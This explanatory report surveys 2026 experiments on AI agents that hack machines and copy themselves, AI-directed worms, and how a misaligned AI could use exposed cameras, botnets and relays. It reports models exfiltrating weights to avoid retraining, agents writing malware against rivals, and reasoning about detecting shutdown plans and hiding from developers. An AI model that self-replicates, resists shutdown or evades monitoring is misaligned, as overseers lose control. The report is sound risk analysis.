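In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could break into another computer and set up a working AI model there. Each run used two simulated computers, one running the agent and the other running a website with a deliberate security flaw. The agent received the task in a single instruction and then worked without human help. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

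| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The highest figure, 81%, is for a model copying another model rather than itself. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy the larger Qwen model. Only the Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, roughly the number of weights. The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one, probably because it was newer.

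The models improved rapidly over a year. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Its successor, Opus 4.5, also took control every time and produced a working copy in 16% of runs. For both models, installing the copy was much harder than breaking in, which fits AISI's findings from a year earlier. Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that difficulty by February 2026.

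The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. The model broke into the second computer and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third computer, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The model made these three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

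That chain was a single demonstration. In repeated tests on simulated computers, excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each copy had only one try and the results were independent, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy. But a real intruder could try again, so a low success rate would slow the spread more than prevent it.

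### A worm in a simulated company

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, described a worm directed by an AI model. The researchers, mostly from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. These included Linux and Windows computers and some IoT devices, all with common security weaknesses.

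The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found weaknesses in about 31 of the machines, gained full control of 23 and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations. The worm used a model from 2025 that was free to download and could run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

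The IoT devices were too weak to run the model, so copies of the worm on them sent queries to a model on a more powerful machine. The devices extended the worm's reach but added no capacity to run the model. Five of the 33 machines were counted as having a GPU, but in the main experiment the researchers ran all the models on their own shared GPUs to save hardware. Guan and colleagues report that, in a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing a model on a new GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

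Single attacks often failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated from the paper's figures that about 37% of attempts got from finding a weakness to launching a copy. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 60% with two independent tries and about 90% with five. A worm whose individual attempts usually fail can therefore still take over most of a network if nobody stops it from trying again.

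Most failed break-ins came from mistakes in the code the model wrote rather than a bad choice of approach. Guan and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's modest size, so a stronger model would probably fail less often.

The worm differed from Mirai most in its ability to adapt. It worked out a separate plan for each machine, whereas Mirai tried a fixed list of passwords. It could also read published warnings, which let it exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Repairing one flaw would close one route, but the worm could still look for others.

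Guan and colleagues withheld much of their method and gave the worm no way to hide. They kept the safety barriers outside the simulated machines, where the worm couldn't reach them. This was sensible because the agent rewrote its own code several times after an attack or a copy failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. It was still pursuing the goal the researchers had set, so this is evidence that it used unexpected methods, not that it had its own wish to spread.

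### Fifteen TV boxes

Both of these experiments needed at least one powerful GPU, which a camera or a TV box doesn't have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap devices could replace the GPU. They ran three separate experiments, which news reports sometimes describe as if they were one.

The first was about hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so they split the model into pieces and ran one piece on each box. The model worked, but very slowly. *Claude团队又搞事* (roughly, "The Claude team is at it again"), published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026),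 gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one.

At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out a break-in would take three days. The researchers set up the boxes themselves on one local network, so the experiment does not show that an AI system could do the same. Boxes in 15 different homes would probably be slower, because data would have to travel between the pieces of the model over the internet.

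The second experiment tested whether a small model, with 9 billion parameters, could cope with unfamiliar hardware. It got an AI model running on eight of nine types. This is an advantage over ordinary malicious software, whose developers usually have to prepare for each type of device in advance. But 华尔街见闻 reports that the nine included a Mac and a machine with a powerful gaming graphics card, so the result doesn't mean that the model could run on eight out of nine household devices.

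Only the third experiment tested spreading. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, with no login required to make the break-in easy, and put a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Of the downloadable models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

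According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2's task was to spread a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than itself. The Palisade experiment likewise used Claude to install a less capable model. A self-sustaining worm would need a model small enough to run on weak devices and capable enough to make the next copy, and no model in these experiments met both conditions.

Zhou and Freeman think this gap will soon close. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

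The forecast is plausible given how quickly the Palisade results improved, but it is about a simplified test. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to break into real devices, stay on them and run on hardware as slow as a TV box. Even a botnet as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

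### How fast could it spread?

Mirai grew from a single address to nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours, or about 16 doublings. An AI worm that doubled once a day would need about 16 days to grow that much.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to take days to double, so even 16 days may be too short. The other two experiments give different speeds, but neither is easy to apply to the real world.

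| Case | Time to double | Time to reach about 65,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Varied | 20 hours |
| Palisade's chain, if every copy kept copying | 54 minutes | 14 hours |
| One doubling a day | 1 day | 16 days |
| Toronto worm's average over a week | 1.6 days | 25 days |
| Household devices, if "days" means three | 3 days | 48 days |

The Palisade figure, which looks as alarming as Mirai, assumes that every attempt works and that each copy immediately finds another poorly protected server with a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's simulator of such an outbreak assumes that agents would hack and spread as well in the real world as they did in the tests. The Toronto figure could be too high, but it could also be too low,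 because the worm had only 33 machines to attack and its growth had to slow as it ran out of targets.

A slow worm gives defenders more time, but only if they notice it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. After ten days, a worm that doubled every day would have about 1,000 copies, and one that doubled every three days would have about ten.

Slow spread also makes an outbreak easier to reverse. Suppose each copy takes a day to produce another. If defenders find and remove copies after half a day on average, each copy produces about 0.5 new copies on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If removal takes two days, each produces about two, and the outbreak grows. Removing copies quickly from many devices can therefore matter more than finding all of them.

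Relying on owners to deal with infections works least well for household devices, because their owners seldom know that anything is wrong. Internet providers are better able to detect infections because they could notice the traffic, and they could then quarantine the infected customers' devices.

Sixteen days is slow only compared with Mirai. The CameraSwarm operator took 35 days to compromise about 14,500 devices. A worm whose infections doubled every day would reach that number in about 14 days, and one whose infections doubled every three days would take about 41. At these speeds, an AI system could compromise as many devices as a capable human intruder within a few weeks.

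### Are the experiments realistic?

Critics mainly complain that the researchers made the targets too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, pointed out that the machines in Anthropic's spreading test had no login and that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and argued that it still had not demonstrated what the headline claimed.

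The researchers in the other two experiments admit much of this. In Palisade's tests, each target had one simple flaw and none of the monitoring or traffic filtering that a company would normally use. The instruction also specified which machine to attack, so the agent didn't have to search the internet for one. In the Toronto network, every machine was vulnerable. Guan and colleagues call that density artificial because real networks mix weak machines with well-protected ones.

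This objection is serious for a server with an expensive GPU, but weaker for household devices, because CameraSwarm and Kimwolf showed that many of them are that easy to enter. However, nobody has shown a capable model running usefully on household devices and spreading from there.

Another objection is that a language model is too large to move around unnoticed. The Qwen model copied in most of Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. That is roughly 10,000 times as much data as a device infected with Mirai would send in the same time while looking for new victims, which typically used less than 250 bytes a second.

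Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. He thinks the most powerful models can't feasibly replicate themselves today because they need so much hardware.

Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in the data centres where AI companies work, so one more may not stand out. They also found that successful runs differed in how they moved and set up the model, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches them all. This is a good reply for data centres but a poor one for homes, where, as Stanciuc reports, a worm would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Smaller models would make the transfers less conspicuous, but those are the models that still fail at the full chain.

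The last objection is that nobody has publicly documented an AI model spreading itself this way outside a test. This is stronger evidence against large outbreaks than against small ones. A model that had reached tens of thousands of homes would have left a lot of traffic and many infected devices for researchers to find, while a few copies on rented or stolen servers could be much harder to spot. The lack of cases also doesn't show whether models are unable to spread or could but have not tried.

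### Would a model try without an instruction?

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although its measure of the ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is some of the best evidence that the ability can grow separately from the tendency to use it. Air and colleagues, who cite the figures, add that current systems may not have lasting motives to replicate.

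Models have tried to copy themselves in tests designed to give them a reason to. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had a chance to copy its weights out of the company's control, it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In 2025, Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao gave models access to a group of computers and put them under pressure to keep a service running, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. These experiments show that some conditions can lead models to attempt this, but they do not measure how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

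A conflict over work can also lead AI agents to write malicious code. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's cybersecurity team, described another Anthropic test in *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (August 2026). Three groups of Claude agents were each told to convert the same software into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Within four hours, they had written self-replicating malware to attack their rivals. The malware was an ordinary program rather than a copy of the model, and it stayed inside the test machine. Nobody had asked the agents for malware. They wrote it because it helped with a harmless assignment, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about intermediate goals.

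Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cases from July 2026 in which models reached real systems during security tests. This happened partly because Anthropic's test environments had internet access by mistake and the models treated what they found as part of the exercise.

Refusals are another sign of a model's inclination, but an unreliable one. In Palisade's experiments, the larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. Changing the wording of the task could also change whether the model refused. Users can remove an open model's refusals through further training. Refusals may therefore prevent some accidents, but they won't stop a person who wants to build a worm, and they might not last in a misaligned system with a strong reason to spread.

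### What people already do with AI agents

Most of the outside experts who commented on the Palisade study were more worried about criminals than about AI systems acting alone. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the result was "more a worm with a planner attached" than a new kind of machine life. Watkins expected attackers to use agents mainly to speed up familiar kinds of crime.

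This has begun to happen. In July 2026, reports described a small botnet that someone had built with Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets an AI agent work through a computer's command line. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by people using AI agents had clearly increased since September. The methods were mostly old, but agents made the attacks faster and cheaper and kept them going for longer. The agency thought that good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

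These cases are better evidence of what AI systems can do than of what they are inclined to do, because a person supplied the goal. They also suggest that self-replication is the wrong test of whether an AI system could control sensors. Mirai's operators controlled hundreds of thousands of devices from a few servers, and each device needed to run only a small program. An AI system could likewise control a camera remotely, without running a language model on it.

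Such a system would avoid the slowness of the TV boxes, but it would lose the main advantage of a self-replicating worm, which is having no central off switch. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can notice the activity and close the account. If it runs on rented or stolen machines, defenders have to find those machines, but there are far fewer of them than cameras.

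## How much could an AI learn from what the sensors see?

If an AI system controlled a thousand cameras, most of them would show nothing relevant to its goals. To find out whether a delivery had reached a warehouse, for example, it would need a camera that showed the loading bay, and it would have to know where and when the footage was recorded. It would then have to pick out the right van and match the delivery to an order it had read about elsewhere. If any of these steps failed, the feed would be almost useless.

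The best AI models now answer some hard questions about video better than human volunteers do. They are much less reliable at locating an ordinary street or following events for hours, and even a very accurate system fails when searching a whole city for one person.

### Placing a picture on the map

A camera's internet address usually shows which country it is in and often which region, but not which building. Any further clues to its location have to come from the picture.

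*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can use such clues. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general-purpose model they tried, placed 24% of 4,536 Flickr photos within 1 km of the correct location and 41% within 25 km. On 5,000 street-level pictures, the figures were only 7% and 16%.

Even the 7% overstates how well Gemini could locate the street pictures from the scene alone, because 274 of them had their coordinates printed on them. If Gemini read all of those correctly, it placed only about 1.6% of the others within 1 km. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 4.4%, which also suggests that much of the success came from reading the printed coordinates. The street pictures are probably the better guide to security cameras, which mostly show car parks and doorways, although many of these cameras do print a label or the time on the image.

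Jiang and colleagues also found that specialised location programs had been scoring well partly by recognising the photographer. In the standard street-level test, 98% of the pictures came from people whose other pictures were in the programs' reference data. When the researchers removed that overlap, the leading program, PLONK, fell from 74% to 47% accuracy at naming the right country. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. Gemini doesn't use the reference data, so it stayed at 66% and moved from fourth place to first. A misaligned AI system that could already use a model like Gemini would therefore gain little from a specialised tool.

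Other tests give smaller errors, but they used different pictures. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), half of Gemini 3 Flash's guesses were within about 9 km of the true location, but the average error was 521 km because a few guesses were extremely far off. This is a problem for a system that has to act on one guess without knowing whether it is one of the bad ones. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found that accuracy also varies by region, with models scoring up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others.

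Models have been better than some people at working out where an image was taken, but not better than experts. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, against 996 km for the human reference. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with finalists in the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street scene is. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned a score equivalent to an error of 207 km, while the experts' score was equivalent to 70 km. The comparison was rough because it counted the better of two experts' guesses in each round, and the experts had a map but only one minute.

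The models in that test could turn, zoom and walk along the street, which a fixed camera can't do. This difference may matter less than it seems, since the four best models at finding coordinates averaged no more than about three steps per task. When Mao and colleagues cut away the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Anyone trying to locate a fixed camera also needs to succeed only once.

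### Watching for hours

Many older test scores for video understanding are hard to trust. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 sets of multiple-choice questions about videos. On 35 of them, programs that saw no frames scored nearly as well as a model that watched the video, by exploiting the wording of the questions and answers or similarities between questions. They also shuffled the frames for 51 sets, and models typically kept 96% of their score, so most of those questions did not really test whether a model could follow events in order.

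Song and colleagues then collected 840 of the hardest questions that couldn't be answered with such shortcuts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% correctly, human volunteers 55.0%, and the best downloadable model 19.0%. GPT-6 Astra had tools for choosing and enlarging frames, but these don't explain its whole lead over the downloadable models, because Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with the same fixed input as those models.

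The gap matters because an AI system hiding from its developers might have to rely on a downloadable model. However, the downloadable models in that comparison were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones and found a much narrower gap. Kimi K2.5 scored 48.6%, while the best proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 56.3%.

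The videos lasted 109 minutes on average, and people answered 84.4% of the questions correctly. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Models did worst at counting, where the best scored 35% and people scored 74%. One reason is that the leading models received only 128 frames from each video. If the frames were evenly spaced, there was one every 51 seconds, and a man who crossed the picture in ten seconds would appear in a frame only about one time in five. A watcher would want to ask questions like "How many times did the man appear in this video?", but a model can't count appearances that fall between the frames it receives.

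Newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra choose which frames to examine. This should help, but Song and colleagues found that all three leading systems scored lower on videos longer than ten minutes.

Surveillance footage is hard to analyze because the people in it are often small and blurred, and nobody has edited it to draw attention to the important moment. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for such footage that tracks people, cuts the video into clips around them, indexes the clips, and passes the most promising ones to a video model. The system answered 66% of 1,041 multiple-choice questions correctly, but was poor at finding when something had happened. The times it gave overlapped with the correct ones by only 13.6%, measured as the time the two had in common divided by the total time they covered. If the event and the answer each lasted ten seconds, they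 would share about 2.4 seconds.

An AI also learns more from sensor data when it knows what to look for. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small Google model could spot unusual behaviour in clips of one to three seconds. With the best instruction, which listed the kinds of behaviour that counted as unusual, the model caught 53% of the unusual clips. With the same instruction minus the list, it caught fewer than 5%, because it called almost everything normal. Larger and newer models would presumably do better with or without a list. But a misaligned AI system would often be looking for something nobody had listed, such as the first sign that people were about to shut it down.

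### Why one face is so hard to find in a city

Following someone requires recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports that the best methods have almost reached the maximum score on the standard tests, but that changes in viewpoint, pose, lighting and image quality still cause problems. Such changes are common across a city's cameras. Vehicles can be easier to follow, because a readable number plate identifies a car more reliably than clothing identifies a person.

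Science & Technology in Policing (2026) defines two measures of accuracy in a report on face recognition for the British police. The first is how often the system recognises a person who is on its list, and the second is how often it wrongly reports a match for someone who isn't. In a large search, the second usually determines whether the results are useful.

Suppose a city has 5,000 cameras that each record 2,000 passing faces a day, or 10 million in total. An AI system is looking for one person, who passes a camera ten times that day. If it recognises them nine times out of ten, it gets nine correct alerts. If it also mistakes 0.1% of the other faces for that person, it gets about 10,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in 1,100 is correct.

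| False-match rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.0003% | 30 | 9 | 23% |

The last row uses a false-alert rate from police use of live facial recognition in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year when more than three million people walked past the force's cameras. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. These alerts were for anyone on a police watchlist, so a search for one person with the same settings should produce fewer.

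An intruder using other people's cameras could not count on such a low rate. The police choose where to put their cameras, but an intruder has to use cameras where they already are, and one on a shop ceiling may show mostly the tops of people's heads. A stricter system also gives fewer false alerts but misses more of the people it is meant to find, and the London figures don't include those misses.

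Even a very low false-alert rate is little use when wanted people are rare enough among those scanned. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The campaign group, which opposes the technology, calls the figures laughable. The false-alert rate was about 0.0003%, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police presents as a success, but the station cameras produced no correct alerts.

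Error rates also differ between racial groups. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that a test of face searches in Britain's national police database found false-match rates of 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. These rates are not in the table because searching a large database is a different task from watching for a few faces in a crowd. They are more relevant to a system that tried to identify everyone it saw. In London, eight of the ten false alerts that the BBC reports involved black people, though the police say the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

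Searching a single street is far easier. If 2,000 faces pass its camera each day and the person passes twice, a 0.1% false-match rate gives about two false alerts and two correct ones. The Israelis reportedly had this kind of advantage in their Tehran operation, because they knew where the bodyguards parked. Watching for several days also helps, but only to a limited extent, because a stranger who resembles the target and works in the same street will cause the same false alert every morning.

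### Searching the planet from above

False matches also limit searches of satellite pictures. The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If a model checked each square kilometre for a new data centre and wrongly reported one in 0.1% of them, it would produce about 149,000 false matches. A few hundred real data centres would be hard to find among them.

Most tests don't measure this kind of search well. Google researchers point out in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (2026) that one satellite picture can contain many things worth finding, and one query can match many pictures in an archive. They trained a model on more than 200 million examples, and it clearly outperformed earlier models on tests of such searches. Performance on those tests is a better guide to how well a model could search the whole planet than its ability to label one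 picture as "harbour" or "forest".

Unusual scenes are another weak point to measure, since a misaligned AI system might care most about the sites that look least like its training pictures. *RRS-10K* (2026) tests models on rare scenes photographed from above. The models' average scores ranged from under 1 to about 88 out of 100 depending on the measure, so any single figure for "understanding satellite images" is close to meaningless. A better model also can't recover detail that the picture doesn't contain, and a truck is still only a pale spot in free satellite images.

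### 110 years of video a day

The amount of video would be a problem even for a model that never made mistakes. Suppose an AI system tried to watch all 40,000 open cameras that Bitsight found, and each sent 2 megabits a second, a reasonable figure for ordinary high-definition video. Together they would send 80 gigabits a second, or about 860 terabytes a day. That is as much data as 7,000 copies of the large Qwen model that agents copied in Palisade's experiments.

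It is also 960,000 hours of video a day, or about 110 years' worth. Watching it all would take 120,000 people, each watching one screen for an eight-hour shift. An AI system could replace them, but it would need a great deal of computing power.

Interpreting footage was already expensive for criminals. Trend Micro's *Exposed Video Streams* describes requests on underground forums for people to watch exposed cameras and write down personal and payment details, for about $15 per second of video. An hour would cost $54,000 at that rate, so the buyers presumably wanted only a few valuable seconds. Still, the offer shows that a stream was worth little to them until someone had watched it. A model that can watch the video removes much of this cost, so progress in video models matters more to this question than the number of open cameras.

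Moving so much video would also be hard to hide. A household might not notice its own camera's share, because many cameras send video to the cloud anyway. The combined traffic, at 80 gigabits a second, would fill 4,000 home connections of 20 megabits a second each. A large data centre can handle that much, but the traffic would appear on its operator's monitors and someone would be billed for it.

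The volume of sensor data makes it unlikely that an AI system could secretly watch everything. It protects a particular building much less, because a single camera produces only about 22 gigabytes a day.

### What the cameras point at

No survey has sorted the exposed cameras by what they show. The best clue is that most of the cameras Bitsight found seemed to be on home connections. Others showed factories and passengers on public transport. 404 Media also lists cash machines and pet cameras. Most exposed cameras seem to show homes, shops and streets, and most of what happens there would be useless to an AI system pursuing a large goal.

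Some of the open cameras, however, showed operations inside data centres, according to TechRadar's *Researchers discover 40,000 private webcams exposed online*. Trend Micro found exposed cameras in meeting rooms, security guards' rooms, government buildings and crisis management centres. Even a camera in an ordinary office may show confidential text on a whiteboard or computer screen.

These examples prove that sensitive rooms are sometimes visible, but they are weak evidence of how often. Security companies publish their most alarming finds, and neither Bitsight nor Trend Micro reports what share of crisis rooms or data centres had an exposed camera. The places that would matter most to a misaligned AI system, such as AI laboratories and the data centres that run their models, generally have professional security staff and good reasons to keep cameras off the public internet, so they are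 probably less exposed than living rooms.

Even a camera in the right neighbourhood covers very little ground. *CCTV-Exposure* (2022), a study of 450 mapped cameras around the centre of Jyväskylä, Finland, assumed that a typical camera can identify people within ten metres. At that range, 450 cameras would cover only 0.14 square kilometres, even if each could see in every direction. Cameras with better lenses can identify people at 20 metres or much farther, and doubling the distance would quadruple the area.

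Area is an imperfect measure, though, because owners put cameras where people have to pass. A camera above the only entrance to an office can record everyone who works there while covering less ground than a tennis court. It can't record why they came or what they said inside.

### Would email tell it more?

A sceptic could argue that an AI system has little reason to use cameras when so much information is already written down. Email and documents contain names, dates, plans and reasons, and a language model can read them with far less computation than it needs to process video. If an average email is 50 kilobytes, one camera produces as much data in a day as about 430,000 emails. A calendar can also show that engineers will visit a building next Tuesday, before any camera could record them arriving.

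Phone location data has similar advantages. Each record includes a time, a place and a number that identifies the device, so nobody has to recognise a face or work out where a picture was taken. The data can also show where a person goes when no camera can see them. The open web is free, legal to read and full of job advertisements, planning applications and photographs that people have labelled themselves.

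The wartime cases partly support this view, since the CIA's source in Tehran and the shipping records that Russia stole revealed plans that cameras could not show.

Camera footage can help an AI system detect when something it has read is wrong. Plans change, people lie, and developers who distrust a model might plant false documents to see how it reacts. A camera run by someone else is a much better check on an email than a second email from the same mailbox, because whoever forged one email could have forged both.

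Suppose an AI system reads that engineers will come to a building at three o'clock to replace the computers it runs on, and it gives the message a 90% chance of being true. It can also watch the entrance through a camera, which will show people arriving 95% of the time if the visit is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, because of other visitors. Seeing people arrive would raise the probability from 90% to 99.4%, while seeing an empty doorway would lower it to 32%. The system would then think the message was probably false.

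The camera is useful here only because the system had already learned from the email which door to watch, when to watch it, and what an arrival would mean. This is the best reason to treat cameras as a supplement to written information rather than a substitute for it. A live picture also isn't proof, because someone who knew the system was watching could cover the lens, send the engineers in by another door or feed it an old recording.

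## What could the devices be used for besides watching?

A compromised camera has an internet connection, a processor and a place inside somebody's network, which are useful even when its video is not. Criminals and governments have used such devices to flood websites with traffic, hide where they are connecting from and reach other computers. These uses would give an AI system leverage, meaning the ability to make things happen or put pressure on people. Hiding where it connects from and reaching other computers would probably be more useful to a system trying to stay in operation than flooding websites, although floods get the most attention.

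### Floods of traffic

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the combined Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets set a record in November 2025 with a flood of traffic that peaked at 31.4 terabits a second. That was about 50 times the size of the Mirai flood that took KrebsOnSecurity offline for nearly four days in 2016. If two million devices took part, each had to send only about 16 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

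The record flood lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, blocked it automatically. Cloudflare uses the same internet addresses in more than 330 cities, so each device's traffic goes to a nearby site, where software discards whatever looks like an attack. If the flood had spread evenly, each city would have received about 95 gigabits a second. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 gigabits a second can knock most unprotected data centres offline, so the whole flood would have overwhelmed a single data centre. The company's total capacity is 500 terabits a second, about 16 times the peak of the record flood.

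Most floods end before a person could respond. Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2026 says that 96% of the 18.2 million floods it blocked ended within ten minutes, although the longest from a Mirai-type botnet lasted 49.7 hours (Cloudflare, 2026). A short flood can still cause a long outage, because services may take hours or days to recover. Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happens, and it has a commercial reason to emphasize the risk.

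The worst outages have hit organisations that were poorly prepared. In August 2020, floods of traffic halted trading on New Zealand's stock exchange on four days in a row. Censys reports that more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers went offline in November 2016. That outage had a different cause, as attempts to infect the customers' routers with Mirai crashed many of the routers.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an Aisuru attack when the company had an outage in November 2025, but then found an internal fault, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*. More than a fifth of the web relies on Cloudflare, so an ordinary mistake there can disrupt far more websites than a record DDoS attack that its systems block.

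Cloudflare counted 130 traffic floods above one terabit a second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the fall may reflect the police operation against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which is doubtful because the operation took place in March and the count rose sixfold straight afterwards. Attackers also relied more on tricking other people's servers into sending large replies to the victim, so the number of floods is a poor guide to the number of compromised devices.

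Companies don't agree on the total either. NetScout recorded 9.1 million floods in the first half of 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*), while Cloudflare blocked 23.2 million. Each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own customers or sensors.

### Disguise

Hackers and criminals also use compromised home devices as relays, so their traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. A website that blocks the household's address may block an innocent customer.

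In 2024, the U.S. Justice Department announced the end of a relay service called 911 S5, which had used more than 19 million internet addresses, 613,841 of them in the United States. Most of the machines behind these addresses were home computers rather than cameras, and there were probably fewer machines than addresses. The department linked the service to 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion.

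A smaller service, which American prosecutors described in an indictment in May 2025, ran on outdated home routers. Its operators advertised more than 7,000 relays on a website they said had been working since 2004, and they allegedly earned over $46 million. If the number of relays had stayed at 7,000 for 20 years, each would have earned about 90 cents a day. The number surely varied, so this is only a rough estimate of what a household's connection is worth.

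State hackers can manage with fewer devices because they need a fresh IP address for each suspicious connection rather than a large volume of traffic. The Raptor Train botnet had more than 260,000 devices, but Stanciuc mentions another Chinese state-linked network that took control of only 1,500 routers and other devices.

Relay networks also recover quickly. Censys cites Nokia's finding that they stayed about the same size after the March operation and that their control servers were back to earlier levels within weeks. In May, the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf. The arrest would not deter software, though it may deter other people.

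A relay hides the sender from the website receiving the traffic, but not from whoever runs the computer where the traffic starts. A misaligned AI system on its developers' servers would first have to connect to the relay, and a developer who checked outgoing connections could notice that. Relays would be much more useful to a system that had already copied itself to machines its developers didn't control, because using relays would make those machines harder to find.

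### Computing power

A botnet of two million devices has far less computing power than its size suggests, because most of the devices are very weak. Anthropic estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf would match only about 40 H100s, a common type of high-end AI chip, or one chip for every 50,000 devices.

In 2025, xAI had a training cluster of about 200,000 such chips, and the largest clusters have grown since. Matching the 2025 cluster would take 5,000 botnets as large as Kimwolf, or 10 billion devices. That is almost half of all the IoT devices in the world, and most of those are much less powerful than a TV box.

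Training even a model from several years ago would be impractical. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 40 H100s would need about 40 years. A botnet would take even longer, because devices training a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, and home connections are slow.

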